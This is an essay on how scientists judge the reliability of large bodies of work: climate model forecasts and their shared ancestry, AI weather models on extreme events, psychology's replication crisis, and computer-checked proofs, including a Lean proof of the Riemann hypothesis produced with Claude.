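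This is probably the best evidence that climate models get global warming about right. The early forecasts were also risky, because scientists in the 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades. One of the study's four authors works at the NASA institute behind at least five of the 17 forecasts, but the team published its data and code, so skeptical readers can redo the calculations.

The evidence covers only a single number for the whole planet, though, and some forecasts passed partly because the uncertainty was so wide. On a skill scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change, the forecast from 2001 scored between 0.15 and 0.98. All the models in the study are also obsolete. Nobody can test today's models the same way until the 2040s or so, and testing a world model of any equally slow process would require the same wait.

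### Tracing a mistake to its source

In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that when a climate model gets something wrong, finding out which part to fix is extremely difficult and may be impossible.

A climate model has separate modules for the ocean, the clouds, the vegetation and so on, but they influence one another at every time step, so Lenhard and Winsberg call the modularity "fuzzy". Suppose a team installs a new cloud formula and the simulated tropics become too hot. The new formula may be wrong, or it may interact badly with the chemistry code. It may also be an improvement that exposes an old mistake the previous formula happened to offset.

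The way the programs grow makes this worse. Developers add kludges, inelegant fixes that improve the model's results at the time for reasons nobody fully understands. Later code depends on them, which makes them hard to remove. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that observations can test only the model as a whole, a position philosophers call confirmation holism. If they are right, the plan to have experts approve a world model in small patches faces a serious problem, because nobody could tell what any patch contributes to the model's successes or failures.

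Their evidence came from projects that compare models from different centres. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, 31 groups ran their models under the same conditions. The organisers hoped to trace each model's strengths and weaknesses to particular components, but they left many errors unexplained, and later projects addressed that goal less and less.

O'Loughlin thinks these projects are the wrong place to look. The 31 models differed from one another in dozens of ways, and most knowledge of each model stayed with the team that built it. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had warned against this in 1979 with a "first law of climate modeling", which was to change no more than one thing at a time. O'Loughlin also complains that Lenhard and Winsberg never make clear what would count as success. They want modellers to identify how far each component is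 responsible, and a determined sceptic could use that standard to reject any diagnosis.

Modellers have traced plenty of errors. In one follow-up to the 1989 project, researchers found that some of 15 models implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected the clouds, and when they corrected the models' cloud effects using observations, the implied heat flow was in the right direction. More recently, NCAR scientists ran their model nearly 300 times to find out why new emissions data made it too warm, and traced the change mainly to the code that produces clouds.

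A later investigation of CESM2 supports both sides. The model reproduced twentieth-century warming well but made the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, far too cold. Chemical and biological traces of ancient sea temperatures suggest that the world was then 4.4 to 6.8°C colder than before industrialisation. Researchers restored the old cloud code one piece at a time, using the coarser grid to save computing time.

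| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling | Eventual warming if CO₂ doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New cloud code throughout | 9.0°C | 6.1°C |
| Old cloud code throughout | 6.3°C | 3.7°C |
| Old turbulence code only | 8.9°C | 6.2°C |
| Old code for cloud droplets and ice only | 6.3°C | 4.3°C |
| Old code for how ice first forms only | 5.9°C | 3.8°C |
| New code with two corrections | 6.4°C | 4.0°C |

The turbulence code evidently contributed little to the excess cooling. Restoring either of the other two pieces removed nearly all of it, which suggests that the problem lay in how they worked together. The excess cannot sensibly be divided between them, much as Lenhard and Winsberg would expect. Even so, the researchers found that the new code inappropriately limited the number of ice crystals in a cloud and calculated changes in the clouds too seldom, every ten minutes. The last row of the table shows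 the effect of removing the limit and calculating eight times as often.

So modellers can find errors in a program this size, at least when they know it well and can rerun it. But they first need an observation that shows there is an error. Observations from the twentieth century had not revealed this one, possibly because the model overreacted both to greenhouse gases, which warm the planet, and to aerosols, airborne particles that mostly cool it.

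### Models with the same ancestors

Climate scientists usually compare several models because no single one is reliable enough. If models from Colorado, Hamburg and Beijing all produce the same result, that looks much like replication. Pirtle and Meyer (2010) objected that agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that the models are independent, and that the climate literature had not dealt with whether they are.

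Knutti, Masson and Gettelman found in *Climate model genealogy* (2013) that most models in the fifth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, the main international comparison, were close descendants of earlier ones. Some also shared code and ideas with models at other centres. The new models were therefore not independent of each other or of the previous generation, and most people who used them hadn't noticed.

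Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, reconstructed a family tree of 167 models, concentrating on the atmosphere. The finished work, under the same title (Kuma 2023), sorts them into 12 main families. Three families supplied about 70% of the model runs in the sixth round of the comparison, up from about half in the previous two rounds. Kuma and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that the 24 models in the third round were equivalent to about eight independent ones.

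Modelling centres copy code partly because it is available. The largest family of models descends from an American model whose source code anyone can use, and the next largest from a European one that many centres can license. A centre may rename a model it has copied, and outsiders may then mistake it for a new one. But a team may also copy a model because it is good, and two models may resemble each other because both are close to the truth. It is therefore hard to say how much to discount their agreement.

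Climate models developed largely independently can still make the same mistake. As the world has warmed, most models have simulated strong warming in the eastern tropical Pacific, as in an El Niño year, but the surface there has cooled. If the mismatch comes from a fault in the models, it is a correlated error, and adding more models of the same kind won't reveal it. The mismatch could also come from a natural fluctuation in the ocean, and scientists have not settled which explanation is right.

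### The models that ran too hot

CESM2 was one of several models in the sixth round that warmed much more than expected. The usual measure is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. According to *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a Carbon Brief article by some of the scientists involved, 18% of the new models had a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% exceeded the highest value from the previous round.

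The IPCC had mostly given models equal weight and averaged them, a practice known as "model democracy". Doing so again would have raised its estimate of future warming. But a 2020 review by Steven Sherwood and colleagues had used temperature records, evidence of ancient climates and studies of individual physical processes to put the 90% range for climate sensitivity at 2.2 to 4.9°C. Many of the hottest models also reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the ice age simulated it poorly too.

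The IPCC therefore stopped using a plain average of the models to project global temperature. It gave more weight to models that matched recorded warming, and combined the result with a simpler model set to the climate sensitivity that the other evidence supported. Its projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average, depending on emissions.

Counting related models separately had also inflated the average. Mean sensitivity rose by 0.47°C between the fifth and sixth rounds. When Kuma and colleagues weighted the models by ancestry, so that large families counted less, the rise shrank to 0.06°C, though the same weighting widened the gap in forcing between the two rounds.

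Newer evidence has restored some confidence in the hot models. Since 2001, satellites have measured the planet's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy coming in and going out. Eos reports that the imbalance is now almost double what models predicted. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) found that models with low sensitivity cannot reproduce the trend, particularly when reflected sunlight and outgoing heat are examined separately.

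Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, then re-examined the temperature test that had counted against the hot models. The test compares models with the warming of recent decades, and many earlier versions used data starting around 1981. Natural fluctuations, including the cool eastern Pacific, had held temperatures down for much of that period, so models that warmed faster looked worse than they should have. Gyuleva and colleagues filtered out an estimate of those fluctuations, extended the data to 2024 and added the satellite measurements.

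They express the result as the transient climate response, the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles after rising by 1% a year. They estimate it at 1.9 to 2.6°C, compared with the IPCC's earlier range of 1.2 to 2.4°C.

Aris (2026) overstates the finding by opening *The world is on track to warm 25% more* with the claim that the discarded models were right. The hottest models have a transient response of about 3°C, which is still outside the new range. Aris also quotes Gyuleva, who wants more evidence from other sources before being fully confident. Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the filtering but was not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good way to grade models. Sherwood found the conclusion plausible and expected the steep warming of the last few years to raise estimates whatever the method.

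The IPCC was still right to consider evidence beyond the models. If it made a mistake, it was in relying on several studies that all compared the models with mostly the same unusual decades.

### Forecasting from past weather alone

Machine learning offers another way to build such a model. Some of the newest weather models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather, with little or no explicit physics. This makes them close to the black-box simulators at level 1 of the scale for world models. They are very fast, and on ordinary days the best of them match or beat conventional forecasts. A safety case would depend more on how they perform in conditions absent from their training data.

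In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They retrained the model, FourCastNet, without any hurricanes of category 3 or above, and it could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model showed some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in other basins.

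AI models also have trouble forecasting record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared several leading AI models with the European weather centre's main physics-based model in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025). The physics-based model was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models tended to underestimate temperatures during record heat, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

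Both studies used systems from 2022 and 2023, and later ones may do better. But climate projection is almost entirely about conditions outside the data. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C by 2025, and nobody has weather records from a world 3°C warmer. Google's NeuralGCM, which uses conventional physics for large-scale motion and neural networks for the rest, can track the climate of recent decades, but its developers reported in 2024 that it does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. Conventional models also have tuned parts that may fail in a hotter world, but the conservation of energy will still hold there.

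### Trusting some outputs more than others

Climate scientists trust a model more for some results than for others. They have good reason to trust it on the direction and rough size of global warming, because basic physics explains the result, old forecasts of it came true, and evidence from ancient climates supports it. The exact amount of warming for a given amount of carbon dioxide, known as climate sensitivity, is much less certain because it depends heavily on clouds. Rainfall and regional change are harder still to project. Carbon Brief cites drought in south-western North America, where the models' projections are highly uncertain for reasons that have little to do with their climate sensitivity.

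One practical response is to separate a model's weaker results from its stronger ones. Researchers can examine what each model projects for a world 2°C warmer, without asking when that will happen. A hot model reaches 2°C too early, but it may still simulate heatwaves reasonably well at that level of warming.

Where the date matters, Carbon Brief suggests using only models with a transient response between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the IPCC's likely range. That excludes about 40% of the sixth-round models, and the rest reproduce the IPCC's projections quite closely. The next round is under way, and Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) puts its first scenario runs in the spring of 2026. Whoever screens those models will have to decide where to set the upper limit, because Gyuleva's best estimate of the transient response, 2.25°C, is above the old limit of 2.2°C.

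## How psychology published decades of findings that did not replicate

Experimental psychology published a great many false or exaggerated findings even though it had the usual institutions of a science. Reviewers read papers before journals accepted them, researchers cited and built on each other's results, and nearly everyone used the same statistical threshold.

The problem became hard to ignore in 2011, when the most prestigious journal in social psychology published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show future events influencing people in the present. In one, people were better at recalling words that they rehearsed only after the memory test. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018), in *Psychology's Renaissance*, describe how psychologists began to wonder how a respected and well-intentioned scientist had gathered so much evidence for something obviously false. The paper had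 passed peer review, and its nine experiments seemed to replicate one another. When other researchers repeated the work, they did not find the effect.

### Repeating the experiments

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, made the first large attempt to measure how widespread the problem was. Its 270 members repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Teams chose from a small pool of articles at a time, which made it harder to pick easy targets, and usually repeated the last experiment in an article. They asked the original authors for materials and comments on the plan, then registered it publicly before collecting data.

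Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a statistically significant effect. The usual threshold in psychology is about two sigma, which chance alone would pass about 5% of the time. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have been significant again, but only 35 were. The average effect fell from 0.40 to 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology.

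Critics suggested that replications would succeed more often if they used larger samples and followed the original methods more closely. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) did both in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. They repeated all 21 experiments published in those journals from 2010 to 2015 that reported a significant effect and could be repeated with adult volunteers and standard equipment. They first recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. If they found no significant effect, they recruited more people until they had the same chance of detecting one half the size. Thirteen of the 21 experiments gave a significant effect in the original direction.

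In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments from the journal PNAS and replicated the findings of 14.

The largest project so far is SCORE, which began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and involved 865 researchers. Its main replication paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), reports on findings from 164 papers across psychology, economics, education and other social sciences. Of the 58 psychology papers, 49% replicated, about the same rate as in the other fields.

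The table compares the four projects, using averages or medians depending on what each team reported.

| Original papers | Number repeated | Sample size, compared with original | Significant again, in the same direction | Effect size, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three psychology journals, 2008 | 97 | 1.3 times | 36% | 49% |
| Nature and Science, 2010–2015 | 21 | 5 times | 62% | 50% |
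| PNAS, online experiments, 2015–2018 | 26 | 3.5 times | 54% | 45% |
| 54 social science journals, 2009–2018 | 164 | 2.6 times | 49% | 40% |

The replication rates are less certain than they look. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions of success and got rates from 29% to 75%. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original finding wrong, since circumstances may have changed. For example, it isn't clear whether someone repeating a 2009 study of American voters' reactions to President Obama should use Obama or the current president. The four projects also share some researchers, including the psychologist Brian Nosek, who worked on all of them.

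The shrinking effects are harder to explain away. In SCORE, the effect was smaller in the replication for 80% of the papers. Some shrinkage is inevitable when a project repeats only positive results, because overestimates are more likely than underestimates to be statistically significant. But a literature that typically reports effects at twice their real size is misleading even where the effects exist.

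### How honest research produces false findings

Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have 50% power, which means an even chance of detecting an effect that exists, so 50 of the true hypotheses produce significant results. Of the 900 false ones, 5% also do, which adds 45. Just over half of the 95 significant findings are therefore true, even if every study was conducted properly.

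In general, if *p* is the share of hypotheses that are true and *α* is the false-positive rate:

share of findings that are true = (power × *p*) ÷ (power × *p* + *α* × (1 − *p*))

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) used an equivalent formula to show that the share falls quickly once researchers report selectively. They usually do this by p-hacking, which means analysing the data in several ways and reporting the analyses that reach significance. P-hacking needn't be dishonest. A researcher who expects an effect and doesn't find one will naturally look again, perhaps leaving out some odd responses, and will often find good reasons to prefer the analysis that shows the effect.

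*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated 15,000 studies of an effect that did not exist and counted how often at least one plausible analysis came out significant. The table applies the resulting rates to the 900 false hypotheses. Its last column shows the share of significant results that are true if researchers also detect all 100 true effects. That generous assumption alone raises the share in the first row from 53% to 69%.

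| What the researcher is willing to do | False-positive rate | False findings | Share of findings that are true, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one planned analysis | 5% | 45 | 69% |
| Choose between two outcome measures | 9.5% | 86 | 54% |
| Also add participants if the first result fails | 14.4% | 130 | 44% |
| Also adjust for gender | 30.9% | 278 | 26% |
| Also drop one of three experimental conditions | 60.7% | 546 | 15% |

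"False-Positive Psychology" (2011) reported an experiment in which undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental tune, and gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for the age of each student's father, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference. The data were genuine, and journals regularly accepted this kind of analysis.

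Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) pointed out in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that replication can repair much of this. Suppose a second team repeats the 95 findings from the first example, with 90% power and one planned analysis each. It will confirm 45 of the true findings and about two of the false ones, so roughly 95% of the confirmed findings will be true. But if the second team instead repeats the findings of the researchers in the last row of the table, and p-hacks as freely as they did, it will confirm about 330 of their 546 false findings. The two teams' errors are then correlated, much like those of the ten groups of physicists who agreed on a five-quark particle.

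This arithmetic depends on how many hypotheses are true to begin with, which nobody knows for psychology. Goodman and Greenland (2007), replying to Ioannidis, agreed that more claims were false than many people suspected. But they objected that his proof was partly circular, because its model of bias allowed almost no study to provide strong evidence. They were probably right about the proof, but the replication projects have since measured the problem directly.

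### Why the critics missed it

Clues to the problem had been in print for half a century. From 1959 onwards, surveys of the journals found that nearly all published results were statistically significant. From 1962, other surveys found that samples were too small for most studies to detect the effects they were looking for. A field that reported its results straightforwardly could hardly produce both findings. Even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses, studies with 50% power would fail to find a significant result half the time.

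Nelson and colleagues think that researchers published most of their failed studies after finding an analysis that gave a positive result, rather than leaving them in a file drawer, as the accepted explanation held. This would also explain why psychologists did not learn from experience to use larger samples. A 1989 review found that decades of advice to do so had made no difference. Psychologists whose small studies kept succeeding had no reason to think the advice applied to them.

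Reviewers could not see the problem because they read only the finished article, with no record of the analyses researchers had tried and dropped. In 2011 Diederik Stapel, a prominent Dutch social psychologist, confessed to decades of fabricating data. The committees that investigated him also found bad practice in studies he had not made up. One article referred to a six-item questionnaire, but the dataset contained only four of the items. Another experiment left out a different two, also without disclosure. Stapel was an extreme case, but about 65% of psychologists in one survey admitted to leaving an outcome measure out of a report.

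Even when authors disclosed a choice about their analysis, reviewers had little basis for objecting. Simmons and colleagues looked through about 30 articles to see which reaction times psychologists excluded as too fast. Some set the limit at 100 milliseconds, some at 300, and others removed the fastest 2.5%. Each of these rules is defensible, so a researcher could pick whichever gave the result they wanted.

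Few researchers repeated published experiments, because leading journals rarely printed exact replications or negative results. A failed replication would not have settled much anyway, since an experiment can find no effect for many reasons.

Citations didn't help much either. *False-Positive Psychology* called for larger samples. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 article in another leading journal that cited the paper to justify keeping its sample small. Presumably neither the article's authors nor its reviewers had read the paper closely.

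Yet many psychologists had a fair idea of which findings were weak. Before Camerer's team ran the 21 experiments, other researchers bet money on the outcomes, and their bets correctly predicted 18 of them, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). In the PNAS project, 83% of the findings that traders rated highest replicated, compared with 33% of those they rated lowest. Journals were not collecting these useful doubts. Reviewers decide whether an article is good enough to publish, but journals don't normally ask them how likely it is to be true.

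A careful reader at the time could have used some of the same signals to tell better results from worse ones, though imperfectly. The 2015 project replicated 63% of the findings with very strong statistical evidence (results at least that extreme would occur less than one time in 1,000 if there were no effect), compared with 18% of those that only just passed the 5% threshold. Surprising findings replicated less often. The original team's expertise and the importance of the finding made little difference.

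### What the reforms have changed

The main reforms are meant to remove the freedom that makes p-hacking possible. In preregistration, researchers publicly record their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they collect data, much as CMS fixed its selection rules before looking for the Higgs boson. With a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, so neither the authors nor the editors gain anything from a positive result.

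Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. Less bias in the registered reports is the most likely reason for much of the gap, but researchers may also choose the format for riskier ideas or for replications they expect to fail. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found relatively little evidence on whether the format was working as intended.

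Open data lets researchers check a paper's calculations. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises what SCORE found when researchers reran the original analyses of 143 papers. Where the authors had shared both data and code, 77% of the papers gave precisely the same result and 91% at least approximately the same. Where the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, the figures were 11% and 38%. Authors who share their files may also be more careful, which could explain part of the gap. In a larger sample of 600 papers, data were available for only 24%. Rerunning analyses is slow work for people, and AI systems have begun to do some of it.

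Other people can also analyze a study's data differently. SCORE gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts, who chose their own methods. About 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same effect size. An outsider who reads a single published analysis does not see this variation.

It is still unclear whether the newer literature replicates better. SCORE's papers end in 2018, when many of the reforms were only beginning to spread, and they show no clear trend from year to year. The Center for Open Science, which has campaigned for these reforms since 2013, suggests only that they might have improved matters. Nelson and colleagues say more confidently that research practices have improved dramatically, although practices are easier to change than the accuracy of published findings.

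### Self-correction that took fifty years

The Open Science Collaboration saw its results as a sign that science was working as it should. Psychologists exposed the problem themselves, with psychological experiments, and reported it in leading journals. Few other professions have audited themselves so publicly. On this reading, the episode is a reason to trust science, because it shows that scientists can uncover even a widely shared mistake.

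However, the history doesn't make the correction look very dependable. The warnings about small samples had been in print since 1962. Nelson and colleagues credit a handful of largely coincidental events between 2010 and 2012, including Bem's paper and Stapel's confession, with finally changing minds. Correcting the record then took a new non-profit organisation, people willing to spend years on work that journals had seldom rewarded, and eventually money from a military agency. Decades of routine submission, review and citation had not produced any of this.

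Both accounts are true, but the delay matters more to anyone who has to act on a theory. A failed replication in 2015 didn't help someone who had designed a school programme around the finding in 1995. A verifier that relies on a faulty world model would have the same problem, because its guarantee has to hold when the AI system acts.

Peer review, citations and a significance threshold were therefore poor grounds for trust by themselves. Physicists have all three, but they also fix their methods in advance and publish searches that find nothing. The most telling figure in psychology was the 96% of hypotheses that came out as predicted, because a test that almost every hypothesis passes can't separate true ones from false ones. An outsider can ask how often predictions fail without understanding the research. For a world model built by AI, an outsider could similarly ask how many models the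 reviewers have rejected, and whether they ever reject one that its builders badly wanted to use.

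## How mathematics accepts proofs too long for one reader

Mathematicians have used two very different methods to accept proofs too long for one person to read. About a hundred people shared the work of classifying the finite simple groups, and each took the others' word for most of it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI model Claude. Computers checked every step of that proof, and no person has read all of it.

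### A theorem spread over 500 articles

In mathematics, a group is a set of transformations that one can combine and reverse. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing any two of them in succession gives one of the 24, and each has an inverse. Finite groups break down into simple groups roughly as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups. It consists of 18 infinite families and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family.

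Much of the difficulty lay in proving that the list of finite simple groups is complete. The proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), an account by the AI company Axiom. Its strategy goes back to 1954, when Richard Brauer proposed identifying a simple group by its involutions, which are transformations that cancel out when done twice. For each involution, mathematicians study the centralizer, the set of elements that give the same result whether applied before or after it. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every simple group outside the most basic family has an even number of elements, which guarantees that it contains an involution. The rest of the proof divides the possible groups into many cases, which were split among different people.

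Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the effort, declared the classification complete in 1983, but one case was still open, that of the quasithin groups, which are small in a technical sense. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on them but never finished or published the manuscript. Specialists came to know this, but many mathematicians who cited the classification probably did not. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, and their proof took 1,221 pages, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅 notes in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

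The theorem was true all along, so relying on it during those 21 years did not lead mathematicians into error. But an outsider would have had to ask the right people to learn that the proof was unfinished. Psychologists' doubts about weak findings were just as hard for outsiders to discover.

Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon also set out to write a second-generation proof, whose first volume appeared in 1994. The original authors had worked without knowing the final list, published in scattered articles, and sometimes proved the same thing twice. The new proof is a single, shorter account that lists at the outset the earlier results it assumes. It is meant mainly to let people who did not take part follow the argument. Most of those who understood the first proof were growing old, and it would be hard to defend or repair if nobody alive could follow it.

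### An error that nobody had noticed

Specialists knew about the quasithin gap, but in October 2026 Axiom found a flaw in the original proof that nobody seems to have noticed in forty years. Over 24 days, its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof as 43.1 million lines of code that a computer could check. Most of the problems they found were minor, such as typos and mistakes in tables, but the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy ones.

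The most serious one was in the proof of the unbalanced group theorem, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Write O(*G*) for the largest normal subgroup of a group *G* with an odd number of elements. (A normal subgroup is, roughly, a part that one can factor out.) Write C(*t*) for the centralizer of an involution *t*. The group is unbalanced if, for some involution,

O(C(*t*)) is not contained in O(*G*)

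The theorem classifies the groups for which this happens, and the full classification depends on it. Its 1986 proof relied on an assertion that has counterexamples. Axiom's team repaired the argument with a new theorem, and 虎嗅 reports that they worked with Lyons and Solomon, using ideas Solomon had developed in 1976. It helped that two people who understood the old proof were still available.

So mathematicians were right about the theorem even though they had accepted a flawed proof of it. They had other reasons to believe the list. They had spent decades looking for simple groups, and the theory had led them to real ones. For example, Bernd Fischer and Robert Griess independently predicted the largest sporadic group, the Monster, in 1973, and Griess constructed it in 1980. This kind of evidence makes a theorem more credible but doesn't show that every step of its proof is valid. Referees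 and later readers were supposed to establish that, and in this case they failed.

### Referees who were 99% certain

Referees could not fully check the proof of the Kepler conjecture that Thomas Hales announced in 1998. The conjecture, which dates from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, about 74%. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with computer calculations covering thousands of cases.

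The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. They had found no mistakes, but they had reached the limit of what a group of people could check by hand. The journal published the proof, although mathematicians are used to more certainty than 99%.

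Hales then led a team that rewrote the whole proof so that a computer could check it, finishing in 2014. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the work took about 20 person-years and produced about 500,000 lines. AI has since eliminated most of that labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is 13 million lines long and took AI 11 days to write.

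### How a proof kernel works

Most of the recent computer-checked proofs use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. They build on Mathlib, a shared library of about 2.5 million lines in which more than 700 contributors have formalized nearly 300,000 theorems.

Lean's proof kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. For example, a proof that applies the theorem "the square of an even number is even" to the number 6 must include evidence that 6 is even. The kernel rejects the step if that evidence is missing or is about another number. Every theorem the proof uses must pass the same check, as must every theorem behind those, down to the axioms. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and whether or not they understood it.

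The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so anyone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Checkers therefore list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, all general rules of reasoning that most mathematicians use without thinking about them. One allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

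### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers except *s* = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that at every other zero the real part of *s* is exactly ½. The zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If Riemann was right, the number of primes up to *x* never strays from a standard estimate by much more than √*x* × log *x*.

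Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 files of Lean code, with no accompanying paper. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a written version would have been more than 250,000 pages long. At five seconds a line, one person would need about 12 working years to read the code, and only one of the files has any comments.

The mathematicians checked the proof by computer instead of trying to read it. The certificate, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), appeared the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming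 languages, had accepted the raw proof. The checkers worked from an inert copy because compiling Lean code also runs it, so malicious code could in principle have interfered with the checking.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate series of checks, first on the original proof and then on a much shorter version. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the shorter version with Claude and posted it on 25 November. Each version proves five theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to a family of related functions. The table draws on Rubinstein's page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

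| Check | Original, 17 million lines | Compact version, 76,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Files that compile | All 175,187 | All 794 |
| Axioms behind the five theorems | Lean's three standard axioms | The same three |
| Lean's own kernel | Accepted every file | Accepted every file |
| Other checkers | One accepted the proof | Five accepted the proof |
| The formal statements | Rubinstein explains in words why they mean what they should | A program confirmed an exact match with the official statements |

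Rubinstein ran the checks on the original with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that Andrew Sutherland of MIT did the same. An AI related to the one that found the proof therefore helped to check it. The agent only ran other people's checking programs, so the verdicts did not depend on Claude's opinion of the proof, which would have been a serious weakness. Rubinstein and Sutherland both published enough for anyone to repeat the work.

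On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a more traditional attempt at the same problem, a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written by hand. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Critics of an ordinary proof have to find a mistake in the text, but Alpöge's readers didn't need to search 17 million lines for one, because the kernel would have rejected the proof if any step were invalid.

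### Cutting the proof by 99.5%

Volunteers had started trying to shorten the original almost at once. They found that deleting the code the final theorem didn't use would save at most about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. The final argument made up only 6.6% of the original, and the rest built up the mathematics it needed. Sernau's team therefore rewrote the proof from scratch.

The compact version mainly made the proof easier to check. Building the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, while the new one takes one or two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Confidence in the theorem was already about as high as it could get, so the compact version did little to raise it.

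A proof is easier to check independently if the check takes little computing power. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores. Buzzard describes this in a post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). There is no sign that anything was wrong with the machine, but a check is more convincing if the checker doesn't have to borrow equipment from the people who want it to succeed.

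Sernau's team also released a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, documented for human readers. It may help people understand the proof, which they have barely begun to do. Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still unfinished. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 assumptions stated in classical terms, and doesn't yet prove any of them outright. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects distilling the ideas to take years.

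### Making sure it is the right theorem

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

Fermat's Last Theorem is false in Lean if it is stated for all natural numbers, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody could prove the statement and someone would soon ask why. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are dangerous, because the proof then succeeds and people believe it establishes the intended theorem.

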